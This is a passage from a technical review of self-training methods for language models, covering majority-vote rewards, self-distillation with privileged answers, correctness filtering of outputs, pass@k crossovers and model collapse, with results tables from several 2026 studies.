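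With the less destructive scrambling, 32.6% of the CIFAR-10 labels were correct. A model trained on the scrambled labels then labelled 59.3% of the same images correctly. Retraining on those predictions raised its accuracy on new images from 57.8% to 60.1%. Retraining only on the images where the prediction matched the scrambled label raised it to 63.8%, even though this left less than a third of the data.

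They also prove that retraining helps in a simplified two-class case. The proof requires that fewer than half the labels are flipped, that the flips are independent, and that there is enough data for the model to become more accurate than its labels. Retraining helps more when the classes are further apart. It raised accuracy from 89% to 97.7% in one simulation with well-separated classes, but didn't help in another where the classes were close together.

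The scrambled labels came from outside the model and were right more often than chance, so they still carried correct information. A language model's votes come from the model itself, and its mistakes might well be consistent, so whether they cancel out needs to be measured.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the training updates that majority votes and correct answers would give in five language models. They computed both updates from the same set of responses and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

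For a single prompt, the average similarity was 0.5 to 0.6. For large batches, after correcting for the randomness in which prompts they drew, it was between 0.997 and 1.013 for every model, which is indistinguishable from 1. Similarity is higher for large batches because, over 100 prompts, a direction that all the updates share grows 100 times as large, while unrelated errors grow only about 10 times as large.

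A wrong label also has little effect on its own prompt. In batches of 64 or more, a prompt's own responses caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output for that prompt. In one batch, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer, and the update still made correct responses more likely on 82% of them. This helps explain how models can become more accurate than their own majority vote.

The pattern of the errors matters more than their number. If each reward flips at random with probability ε, the average update keeps its direction and shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its size. At 30% it is 40% as large, and at 50% it is zero, which agrees with Lv's experiment, where flipping half the rewards stopped all learning. Wilson and colleagues flipped the same share of rewards by a fixed rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones. These errors all biased the update in the same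 direction, so it no longer matched the correct one. Updates from self-certainty rewards also did not fully match the correct update, because these rewards favour the same kind of response on every prompt.

The comparison leaves out some of the hardest prompts. When every response to a prompt is wrong, scoring against the correct answer produces no update to compare with, but majority voting still rewards the most common wrong answer. In the main model's first batch, the researchers could use only 164 of 256 prompts. The other 92 included prompts the model always got right, where voting does no harm, and prompts it always got wrong.

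Their result also describes single updates, and small differences can build up over a full run. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same prompts in the same order, once with majority votes and once with correct answers. Training with votes mainly made single answers more consistent, while the model trained with correct answers finished with more accurate majority votes on new problems.

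## Does it help to show the self-teaching model the right answer?

Majority-vote training uses the model's own answer as the label. Answer-conditioned self-distillation uses a real answer instead, but shows it to only one of two copies of the model. That copy, the teacher, gets the problem together with a reference solution or feedback on earlier attempts. The other copy, the student, gets only the problem and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities.

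Researchers can test fairly cleanly whether correct information matters by deleting the solution from the teacher's prompt or swapping it for another. This test isn't possible with SSD, which uses no answers.

### How the method works

The student writes a response y to a problem x. The teacher reads that response and computes next-token probabilities at every position, with the reference solution z in its prompt. Training reduces the sum over positions of

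D(teacher(· | x, z, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), student(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

where D measures how much two distributions differ and is usually a form of KL divergence. Suppose the student has to count some cases and gives "6" a probability of 60% and "3" a probability of 30%. If the teacher gives "3" 80% because the solution contains that count, training moves the student towards "3" at that position. The student therefore gets a training signal at every token, whereas GRPO gives one reward per response.

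Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* that training with a teacher that sees the right answer would match reinforcement learning if the teacher were ideal. An ideal teacher follows the formula that He and colleagues derived for majority votes, with correct answers in place of the majority answer. At a penalty strength of 1, if the student is right 20% of the time, the ideal teacher would be right 40% of the time. A small step towards that teacher would go in the same direction as a step of reinforcement learning with correct rewards. A real teacher is the same model as the student with a solution in its prompt, so it may be far from this ideal.

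If the two copies have the same weights and the same prompt, their probabilities are identical, so D is zero and the student learns nothing. If the student still improves after the solution is removed from the prompt, the improvement must come from some other difference between the copies.

### Swapping the solution

On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) applies this method to math problems that come with worked solutions. "On-policy" means that the student trains on responses it has just written. The original recipe gives the teacher a second advantage. It turns on Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, for the teacher but not for the student.

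Adhinarta and colleagues varied the two advantages separately. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with the student's thinking switched off. "Other" means the teacher saw the solution to a different problem.

| Qwen3 model | Untrained | Thinking teacher: correct | Thinking teacher: other | Thinking teacher: none | Non-thinking teacher: correct | Non-thinking teacher: other | Non-thinking teacher: none |
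|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 10.1% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 12.7% | 7.5% |
| 4B | 18.0% | 45.8% | 46.1% | 34.4% | 20.3% | 19.6% | 17.8% |
| 8B | 19.3% | 33.1% | 33.2% | 44.6% | 19.5% | 19.1% | 20.4% |
| 14B | 21.8% | 50.8% | 52.1% | 55.7% | 23.8% | 22.2% | 25.8% |

With a thinking teacher, the correct solution never beat a solution to the wrong problem. Removing the solution had larger effects, making the 4B model 11 points worse and the 8B model 11 points better. These effects may depend on details of the setup, since Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found that removing the solution improved the 4B model by 15 points. Swapping in a solution to the wrong problem is a better test of whether correct information helps than removing the solution, because the teacher still has a worked solution in its prompt.

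The teacher's thinking mode mattered much more, and it also changed how the students wrote their answers. Qwen3 models write a marker when they finish thinking, and the prompt already contains that marker when thinking is switched off. Students whose teachers used thinking mode still wrote another one in up to 70% of their responses, which the untrained models never did. Their responses also became roughly three to six times as long.

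Most of the gain came from restoring a behavior the model already had. The untrained 8B model scored 63.1% with thinking switched on, well above any 8B student with it switched off. With thinking on, the best 8B student reached only 65.3%. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct has no such switch, so the test compared teachers instead. The model gained 3.6 points on average from a copy of itself and 13.8 from a separate thinking model.

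Showing the teacher the solution clearly changes what it teaches, even if the student gains little from the change. Adhinarta and colleagues argue that the solution barely changes the teacher's probabilities, but they illustrate this with a single response, and broader measurements contradict it. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, measured how much of the initial difference between a thinking teacher and its student was due to the solution. For Qwen3-8B, it was 46% on mathematics and 39% on science. Qiu and Agarwal found that adding the solution moved the teacher further from the student in all 12 combinations of model size and thinking modes they tried.

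### New programming problems

Adhinarta and colleagues also tested self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which the teacher receives a successful attempt at the same problem and any error messages. SDPO's developers had reported that it outperformed GRPO on LiveCodeBench v6, but they trained on the benchmark's own problems, holding back only half of each problem's unit tests. Adhinarta and colleagues instead trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. The table gives changes in percentage points after 200 steps.

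| Model | SDPO, training problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Most of SDPO's gains on the training problems also appeared on hidden unit tests. The models had therefore learned working programs for those problems, but not how to solve others.

This does not show that correct information is useless, since GRPO also relies on unit tests and improved on new problems. The researchers also did not run SDPO without the feedback. The large gains on training problems suggest that the student learned from the feedback, but mostly learned solutions to particular problems. Results on science questions were similar. SDPO improved Qwen3-8B about as much as GRPO did in the subject it trained on, but SDPO training on any one of four sciences lowered the model's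 average accuracy in the other areas by 7 to 17 points.

The researchers also argue from the direction of the first update. For all 24 versions of OPSD on Qwen3 models, that update pointed slightly away from the one that reinforcement learning would make on new problems. But some of those versions went on to gain more than 30 points with thinking switched off, so the first update is a poor predictor of the result of a full run.

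### A method that needs the information

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their method, OPST, starts from topic names such as "college mathematics". The model writes a question on the topic, a rationale and an answer. The teacher receives all three, while the student receives only the question. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, shifting 5% of the way towards them after each update.

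After seven rounds, Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, went from 37.5% to 47.7% on MMLU with thinking switched off. The researchers then changed what the teacher saw besides the question:

| Extra information for the teacher | MMLU | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale and answer | 47.7% | +10.2 |
| Rationale only | 45.8% | +8.3 |
| Answer only | 44.6% | +7.1 |
| None | 40.6% | +3.1 |
| Placebo: information from another question on the same topic | 40.2% | +2.7 |

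The standard deviation across three training runs was 0.8 points, so the drop of about seven points without matching information is far too large to be noise. However, the answers were unchecked pseudo-labels that the model wrote itself, with reasoning attached. The experiment shows that the information has to fit the question, but not that it has to come from a correct outside source.

In another test, the researchers switched off their filters and replaced some of the answers with wrong ones. They compared OPST with ordinary fine-tuning on the generated answers:

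| Share of answers replaced | Fine-tuning | OPST |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.8% | 42.7% |
| 25% | 38.1% | 42.1% |
| 50% | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 75% | 33.1% | 40.8% |

With 75% of the answers replaced, OPST still scored 3.3 points above the original model, while fine-tuning scored 4.4 points below it. Fine-tuning trains the model to copy a wrong answer directly, whereas the OPST teacher can give that answer a low probability if it conflicts with the rest of what the model knows.

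This result does not show that OPST learns from wrong answers. OPST reached 40.8% with wrong answers and 40.6% with no extra information, so the wrong answers may have contributed nothing. The researchers also describe replacing only the answers. If they left the rationales unchanged, the teacher could still have read the correct reasoning.

Filtering mattered about as much as the wrong answers might lead one to expect:

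| Questions used | MMLU |
|---|---|
| All | 42.7% |
| Only those that pass a consistency check | 45.4% |
| Those that pass, minus the ones the student finds easy | 47.7% |

An answer passes the check only if the model gets the same answer when it solves the question afresh, and again after rewording the question. The other filter drops questions that the student already answers the same way every time. Together, the two filters provide about half of the total gain without using any reference answers. A wrong answer can still pass the check if the model makes the same mistake each time.

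The moving average was essential. When the teacher copied the student's current weights, accuracy reached only 38.1%, even with the full information. A faster average (20% per update) gave 44.2% and a slower one (1%) gave 45.2%. The reported score is for the averaged teacher, and the student itself scored 45.9%.

More training did not always help. Accuracy was 43.1% after three rounds, peaked at 47.7% after seven, and was 46.2% after both 12 and 20. It was 43.8% with 57 generated questions per round, 47.2% with 171, 47.7% with 285, and 46.9% with 570. The reported setting, seven rounds of 285 questions, is the best in each comparison. If the researchers chose it by its MMLU scores, the reported gain is slightly too high.

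### Why the results disagree

OPST's teacher and student use the same thinking mode, so transfer of thinking cannot explain its gain. Thinking mode also cannot explain the whole disagreement, because providing the correct solution still had little effect when Adhinarta and colleagues switched thinking off for both teacher and student.

Differences between the teacher's and student's prompts probably explain part of OPST's 3.1-point gain without extra information. Sick and colleagues attribute the gain to learning from the averaged teacher, but averaging alone cannot produce it. If the teacher and student start as identical copies with identical prompts, the loss is zero, so the student's weights and their average never change. In the published prompts, the teacher has to act as an expert tutor and give a rigorous derivation, while the student only has to solve the problem step by step. If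 Sick and colleagues kept those instructions when they removed the extra information, the student may have learned to behave as if it had the better prompt. Adhinarta and colleagues' non-thinking models also changed a little when the teacher's prompt contained no solution but was otherwise the same.

The difference in tasks is a more likely reason for the main disagreement. Sick and colleagues ran all these ablations on one model and one multiple-choice test, which they scored by comparing the probabilities of the option letters. Before training, the model scored 37.5%, but 69.9% with thinking switched on, so it could already answer many more questions than its starting score indicates. Showing the teacher the answer and a short rationale could help bring out that ability. When a competition problem takes thousands of tokens to solve, the solution may be much less useful for judging which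 token should come next in the student's own attempt.

With thinking switched on, OPST also raised Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K, which is not multiple choice, from 72.7% to 80.9%. Repeating the placebo test on GSM8K would show whether matching information also matters for written-out mathematics.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, provide some evidence on this. They prepared six references for each of 5,319 mathematics problems, ranging from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace. A thinking teacher trained Qwen3-1.7B on non-thinking responses, and the researchers tested it with thinking on:

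| Reference shown to the teacher | Gain after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | +1.8 points |
| Answer to another problem | +1.7 points |
| Correct answer | +2.4 points |
| Polished correct solution | +3.1 points |
| Full correct reasoning trace | +2.4 points |

The polished solution scored 1.3 points higher than no reference, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for testing six kinds of reference. In a separate test, however, replacing the polished solution with another problem's solution of similar length lowered accuracy by about two points. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the full trace added two points after 50 steps. By step 100, every version tested had fallen below the original model, though the one with the full trace had lost the least. So a relevant solution can probably help in mathematics, but far less than the matching information helped OPST.

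Shrestha and Tessier found no such benefit with a non-thinking teacher. Qwen3-8B averaged 59.5% on four mathematics tests when the teacher was shown correct solutions during training, and 67.6% when it was shown solutions to other problems. On science tests, the two versions differed by less than half a point. Each version was trained only once, so the size of the mathematics gap is uncertain. Shrestha and Tessier tested both versions with a penalty on repeated tokens, which makes the scores hard to compare with other groups' results.

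### Why a correct solution can make a poor teacher

Qiu and Agarwal checked whether the teacher could use the solution. On problems the models had failed in all 12 earlier attempts, showing the models the solution raised their accuracy from 0–3% to 41–64%. The solution also helped the models recover when they had to continue a response that already contained a mistake.

The same models were bad at spotting mistakes. When asked whether a partial response was correct so far, they caught only 13% to 26% of the faulty ones, even with the solution in the prompt. The difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities did not reliably distinguish correct responses from wrong ones either. This is a serious problem because the student learns from those probabilities, not from the solutions the teacher could write.

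Showing the teacher the full solution can be especially harmful when the student also trains in thinking mode. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five thinking models this way, and all five became less accurate on competition mathematics, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. Accuracy fell less when the teacher was shown only the final answer. When they trained Qwen3-4B on non-thinking responses instead, its accuracy with thinking on stayed the same.

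In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B learned from a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B. The student improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher saw only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher also saw the solution. The training procedure was otherwise the same, so showing the teacher the solution seems to have caused the drop.

A possible reason is that a solution in the prompt leaves the teacher with fewer forks. Kaur and colleagues counted a position as a fork if no token had a probability of at least 25%. Adding the full solution cut the typical share of forks in Qwen3-4B's thinking responses from about 8% to under 4%. It also lowered the probability of words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often come just before a model reconsiders. Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" a third less often after training with the larger teacher that saw solutions. A student without the solution still needs to notice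 and correct its mistakes, so copying a teacher that rarely does this could make the student worse.

The decline in these words may be only a symptom. Zhang, Chow and colleagues found that the teacher discouraged the words in both the kind of training that helped and the kind that hurt. Removing them from the training loss barely changed how often the student used them and did not improve accuracy.

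There may still be better ways to use the solution. Qiu and Agarwal tested Purified OPSD, which reduces the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from the solution and keeps the target close to the original model's predictions. They switched thinking on for both copies, so a teacher without the solution would have produced no change. After 100 steps, ordinary OPSD had lowered the three Qwen3 models' scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points, while the purified version had raised them by 0.7 to 1.9 points. This is the best evidence in mathematics that a solution in the teacher's prompt can produce a real gain. Repeating the test with solutions to other problems would show whether the gain depends on having the right solution.

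## When does checking outputs for correctness add something?

Showing a teacher the right answer is one way to bring correctness into self-training. The older way, used in *STaR*, is to check the samples and throw away the wrong ones. Few researchers have directly compared this with training on unchecked samples. Checking has usually helped in these comparisons, but the two training sets often differ in size or in the problems they cover.

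### What a check does to the odds

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, and a check passes correct samples with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. If the model trains on the samples that pass and learns their distribution perfectly, its new odds of being right are

p / (1 − p) × a / b

Without a check, every sample passes, so a and b are both 1 and the odds of a correct answer stay the same, as the zero-gradient result predicts. If correct samples pass twice as often as wrong ones, the odds double every round. A model that starts at 20% accuracy then reaches 33%, 50% and 67% over three rounds.

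Only the ratio matters here, so a check can reject most of the correct samples without doing harm, provided it rejects nearly all the wrong ones and enough samples remain. It is more serious if the check consistently accepts the same wrong answer. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right and pass, 10% are one particular wrong answer that always passes, and the other 70% fail. After one round of training, the model is right 67% of the time, and further rounds change nothing.

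Real models don't learn each problem separately, so these formulas are only a rough guide.

### One round with the model as its own checker

Lee and Liang compared training on checked and unchecked solutions in three subjects. Qwen3-4B answered about 53,000 mathematics, 26,000 science and 9,000 programming questions. It then checked its own solutions in three ways: by guessing the question from the solution and comparing that guess with the real question, by looking for errors, and by judging whether the solution was complete and correct. The researchers repeated each check up to five times and discarded a solution after a single rejection.

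The table shows accuracy in percent on two tests per subject. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

| Training data | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA | HLE | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 39.3 | 50.8 | 8.5 | 45.1 | 37.5 |
| Unchecked solutions | 62.3 | 41.0 | 56.1 | 9.7 | 43.0 | 36.4 |
| One solution per question, each check run once | 63.7 | 41.3 | 55.1 | 11.6 | 46.4 | 39.4 |
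| Eight solutions per question, each check run five times | 69.3 | 46.0 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 41.9 |

Training on unchecked outputs hurt performance only in programming. It helped in mathematics and science, where the lightest check added little further improvement. The most thorough checking setting did best on five of the six tests, but it also sampled eight solutions per question.

Lee and Liang do not report how many solutions passed, so the effect of checking can't be separated from the effect of training set size. Size mattered in mathematics, where the thorough setting gained 8.4 points on average when the researchers kept one accepted solution per question, but only 4.9 when they kept every accepted solution. The gain was also 4.9 points when they replaced the three checks with a plain question about whether the solution was correct.

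Similar settings gave quite different scores. With eight solutions per question, repeating each check five times instead of three raised the AIME 2026 score by 8.3 points and the HMMT score by 0.3. In programming, training with one of the checked settings lowered the LiveCodeBench v6 score by 2.3 points, more than unchecked training did. The harm from training on unchecked programs could therefore be partly noise.

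If the harm is real, the difference in sampling temperature could explain why SSD had the opposite result. Two options with probabilities of 90% and 10% become 94% and 6% at Lee and Liang's temperature of 0.8, but 80% and 20% at SSD's 1.6. SSD's sampling therefore made the less likely approaches more common, while Lee and Liang's made them rarer. Lee and Liang also used a looser top-p threshold, 0.95 against SSD's 0.8.

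Temperature cannot be the whole explanation, because the same settings helped in mathematics and science. The programming questions may have been less suitable. Some came from code golf, where the aim is to write the shortest program, and practising that may not help on LiveCodeBench. There were also far fewer of them, so the full training run of 4,000 steps would go through the 9,000 examples about 28 times, compared with about five times for the mathematics set. But the checked programming sets were repeated even more, because they had fewer examples per question, and most of those runs improved. Running SSD's sampling settings with and without these checks would separate the possible causes.

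The checks also used no outside information, so any benefit from them shows that the model's judgements were somewhat better than chance, as Sick and colleagues found with their consistency filters. It does not show that the model needed reference answers.

### A matched test with an image model

*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests output checking in image generation. A model draws an image, a separate vision-language model criticises it, and the criticism goes into a revised prompt. Only the teacher copy receives the revised prompt, as in answer-conditioned self-distillation. In the checked version, the model draws a new image from the revised prompt, and the example is used for training only if the critic accepts that image.

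The researchers trained Qwen-Image-2.1 both ways with the same settings and random seed. They also tried a version in which a prompt enhancer rewrote the request without seeing any image. Before training, the model scored about 13 on GenEval2, which rates images from 0 to 100 on how well they meet all of a prompt's requirements.

| What the teacher saw | GenEval2 after 150 updates |
|---|---|
| Prompt rewritten without looking at an image | 32.39 |
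| Prompt revised after criticism, unchecked | 37.94 |
| Prompt revised after criticism, checked | 39.37 |

Most of the improvement came without any criticism, and the final check added 1.43 points. With only one run per version, that difference is too small to show a clear benefit. The unchecked run was ahead after 100 updates and again after 140, when it led by 39.43 to 36.86. The checked run then gained 2.5 points in its last ten updates, so which version scores higher depends on when training stops.

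The unchecked version also used substantial information about correctness. The critic had already evaluated the first image and identified its errors, and images it accepted did not go into training. The comparison therefore tests the effect of adding a second check, rather than the effect of checking at all. The two versions also accepted different numbers of examples.

An output can pass a check and still be poor training data. Wu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning an image model directly on the corrected images the critic had accepted. The share of requirements its images met fell from 80.7% to 72.5% within 50 updates.

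### How precise the check has to be

The best-controlled comparison comes from Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*. They started with a version of Qwen3-4B that solved 20.4% of a held-out set of introductory programming problems. They had the model write eight programs for each of 1,500 other problems and ran them against unit tests. They then built three training sets of 1,300 programs each and trained the model on each set with eight random seeds.

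| Programs in the training set | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 20.4% | 41.5% |
| Pass every test | 25.5% | 44.8% |
| Pass at least half the tests, but not all | 22.5% | 41.0% |
| Valid syntax, but fail at least one test | 20.3% | 38.3% |

The middle set contained no fully correct programs, yet training on it gave about two-fifths of the pass@1 gain that training on correct programs gave. Much of a failing program can be right, as with the wrong-answer reasoning traces written by other models. When the researchers also let fully correct programs into this set, the strict check's lead fell to about one point.

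They then fixed the problems and the number of programs and changed only the precision, meaning the share of admitted programs that were correct:

| Precision | Gain in pass@1 |
|---|---|
| 100% | +7.39 points |
| 87.5% | +6.32 points |
| 75% | +5.37 points |
| 50% | +3.59 points |
| 25% | +1.89 points |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to precision, so it extrapolates to nearly zero at zero precision. If training also reshaped the distribution in a useful way regardless of correctness, the gain at that point should be well above zero, so reshaping contributed almost nothing in this setting.

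That does not refute the reshaping account of SSD, because Zhou and colleagues do not report trying SSD's shifted temperature and truncation. But the line suggests that ordinary training on unchecked samples would gain about 1.5 points if about 20% of them are correct, and a smaller experiment could easily miss a gain of that size.

Accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. In another set of runs, the researchers hid three-quarters of the correct programs, as if the check had wrongly rejected them, and filled the training set from the rest. This changed pass@1 by only 0.03 points. Filling a quarter of the training set with wrong programs lowered pass@1 by 1.58 points. Both results fit the odds formula.

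Wrongly rejecting a correct response does more harm in reinforcement learning, because training then makes that response less likely. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with GRPO, and an accurate check of the responses written during training gave these average scores:

| Check used for the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.696 |
| Passes a quarter of wrong programs | 0.629 |
| Rejects a quarter of correct programs | 0.608 |

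On new problems, wrong rejections also appeared to do more harm than wrong passes, by 1.9 points, but that difference could be due to chance. The wrong rejections typical of mathematics checkers should therefore matter more in reinforcement learning, while the wrong passes typical of unit tests should matter more in filtering.

Drawing more samples did not make up for a poor check. Increasing the number of programs per problem from eight to 32 added 1.62 points with the strict check. With the partial check, it added 0.31 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

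### Three rounds with a strict check

Zhou and colleagues also ran a longer experiment in which Qwen3-14B had to write complete video games for Godot, an open-source game engine. They first trained it on 111 reference projects. In each round, the current model wrote eight projects for each of the 111 training tasks, and the researchers kept up to two per task that launched without errors. They added these to the reference projects and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the combined set.

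They tested every version on 25 tasks from kinds of game that were not in the training set:

| Training data | Projects that launch cleanly | Tasks with a clean launch in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference projects only | 8.8% | 84% |
| Plus round 1 (67 new projects) | 13.6% | 88% |
| Plus round 2 (123 new projects) | 30.9% | 100% |
| Plus round 3 (186 new projects) | 42.2% | 100% |
| Plus 67 projects from round 1, lenient check | 8.6% | 84% |
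| Plus 67 copies of reference projects | 5.6% | 84% |
| Plus as many projects as in round 1, from a later model | 22.4% | 100% |

The lenient check only opened and closed each project, and it passed 887 of 888. Of the 67 projects it contributed, 54 were broken, and training on the 67 produced no gain. Because the lenient check filtered out almost nothing, this is close to a matched comparison of checked and unchecked self-training, and in the first round the whole gain depended on checking the outputs.

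The last row helps explain why later rounds added so much. Training on the same number of projects worked far better when they came from a later model, so the data was getting better as well as more plentiful. When the researchers retrained the three rounds with three new seeds, launch rates averaged 13.3%, 26.4% and 43.7%.

We can't conclude much from the lenient check's failure, for two reasons. Its 67 projects were mixed with 111 reference projects, which limited how much they could reshape the model's distribution. The researchers also used it for only one round, so we don't know what three unchecked rounds would have done.

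The check selected for a clean launch, which is also a modest standard. A separate model judged whether each game did what its brief asked. Over the three rounds, the number of projects per 100 that launched and followed the brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4, but their share of the projects that launched fell from 57% to 34%. Most of the additional projects that launched were therefore not the games the brief asked for.

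### Better odds or new abilities?

To see whether training has added abilities or only made a model more consistent, researchers give the original model many attempts. Suppose it solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Training raises this to 30% on one problem and lowers it to 0.2% on the other:

| | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34% | 96% |
| Trained model | 48% | 56% |

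The trained model wins with eight attempts and loses badly with 64. This reversal is called a pass@k crossover.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found one even though the check was exact. The task was to write a small program that transforms text, given two examples of what it should do. An interpreter ran each program on further examples, and Strozzi kept only the programs that got them right. After each of two rounds, Strozzi trained a new model on that round's programs alone. The tests had 200 easier and 200 harder tasks.

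| | Easier, pass@8 | Easier, pass@64 | Harder, pass@8 | Harder, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

All four independent training runs scored lower than the starting model at 64 attempts on both sets, so correct labels did not stop self-training from narrowing what the model could do. A filter can only keep solutions the model already finds, and if most of them use the same few approaches, training favours those approaches.

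The game experiment showed no crossover within 32 attempts, possibly because the reference projects stayed in the training set. In addition, all 815 of the starting model's failures on the training tasks came from errors that stopped the engine from reading a file. Learning to avoid those errors would help with almost any game.

Even so, Zhou and colleagues found no clear sign of new abilities. The final model solved four test tasks that the starting model had failed in all 32 attempts, but the starting model also solved all four when given 512 more attempts at each. The practical improvement was still large, since the starting model needed 25 to 35 attempts to match one attempt by the final model.

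*Phantom Gains* (2026) found the same limit in competition mathematics. The original model could already solve, in several attempts, every problem that it newly solved in one attempt after self-training. Of the problems hardest for the original model, it solved eight to eleven more per run after learning from a separate teacher, but at most two after self-training.

### Repeated rounds without outside labels

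In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) compared a model's own checks with correct answers over several rounds. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. Gemma 3 4B wrote eight solutions per puzzle and judged each one 16 times. The researchers then trained it to prefer the solutions it had mostly accepted over those it had mostly rejected. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

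| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round, own checks | 40.7% |
| Two rounds, own checks | 43.3% |
| Three rounds, own checks | 44.1% |
| One round, correct answers | 46.6% |
| One round with own checks, then one with correct answers | 53.2% |
| Two rounds with own checks, then one with correct answers | 52.6% |

Three rounds of self-checking achieved less than one round with correct answers, and using correct answers after a self-checked round still added 12.5 points. In the reverse order, when training started with correct answers and then used the model's own checks on slightly harder puzzles, accuracy changed by only −1.2 to +1.4 points. Using correct answers on those harder puzzles added 6.7 points.

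The gap between using a model's own checks and using correct answers differed by model. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 2 points from its own checks, compared with 13 from correct answers. Gemma 3 12B reached 52.8% when it could also revise its solutions after criticism, close to its 53.6% with correct answers.

It is unclear what produced the large first gain. In a sample of 100 solutions, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of 50 correct ones and 21 of 50 wrong ones, barely better than chance. After one round of training it accepted 31 correct and 9 wrong, yet the second round added only 2.6 points. If the gains came from the information in the check, the more accurate check should have produced the larger gain. The first round may have taught the model something simpler, such as to finish its answers. Training on randomly labelled pairs would test this, but Qi and colleagues do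 not report such a run, and neither they nor Strozzi include a version without the check.

Self-checking also left the model's reach unchanged. Over the three rounds, pass@32 moved only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

### Model collapse

Worries about repeated self-training go back to work on model collapse, in which models get worse when trained on text generated by earlier models. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each new language model on the previous one's output. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly repetitive and meaningless text.

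Rare content disappears by chance during sampling. A word with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 draws. If it doesn't appear, a model that learns only from those draws will never produce it, and neither will its successors.

Keeping the original data limits the damage. Suppose each generation estimates an average from n samples drawn around the previous generation's estimate, where a single sample has variance σ². Each generation adds an error with variance σ²/n, so after t generations the total is

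t × σ²/n

If every generation keeps all the earlier data, the new samples in generation t make up only 1/t of the pool. They add a variance of σ²/(n × t²), and the total is

σ²/n × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations there are. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported the same contrast for language models, which collapsed when new data replaced the old data but not when the data accumulated.

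Checking the synthetic data is another defence, which *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses for linear regression, with a check that may itself be biased. Whether one round improves the model depends on how biased the check is, how selective it is and how much synthetic data there is. A biased check can help at first by removing random errors. If it keeps favouring the same mistake, later rounds will reinforce that mistake, as in the example of the wrong answer that always passes.

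A check on final answers can miss errors of this kind. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives the example of a solution that states 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends with the correct answer, 45. Its method recomputes every arithmetic step and discards such solutions. The paper attributes the continued rise in accuracy over repeated rounds to this stricter filter.

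SSD's truncation is designed to remove rare tokens. Each additional round would remove more, eventually including the useful alternatives. Zhang and colleagues tested only one round.

### Do only checked gains accumulate?

These results suggest that reshaping gives a limited gain early on, while correctness labels let gains build up over several rounds. The limit on reshaping is plausible in theory, because pure sharpening has to stop once the model's most likely answer has all the probability, and removing the tail has to stop once no tail is left. In the five-round entropy study, accuracy never rose much.

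The evidence for the second half is mixed. The table shows how many percentage points each round added on each experiment's own measure. The figures for text programs are averages over four training runs.

| Task | Check | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Clean launch | +4.8 | +17.3 | +11.3 |
| Introductory programming | All unit tests | +5.3 | +2.6 | not run |
| Text programs, easier | Exact | +7.2 | +1.9 | not run |
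| Text programs, harder | Exact | +5.1 | +2.8 | not run |
| Logic puzzles | Model's own judgement | +9.7 | +2.6 | +0.8 |

Correctness labels do not guarantee that gains keep accumulating. Gains were larger in later rounds than in the first only on the video games. On text programs with exact checks, gains shrank almost as quickly as on puzzles with self-checks. Singh and colleagues also filtered outputs with correct labels, and their programming gains came mostly in the first round.

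Gains seem to continue as long as each round produces solutions to training problems that the previous round could not solve. In the game experiment, the new projects covered 48 of the 111 training tasks in round 1, 77 in round 2 and 101 in round 3, which left few tasks for a fourth round to add. In introductory programming, the number of training problems with a correct solution grew from 527 to 660 between rounds.

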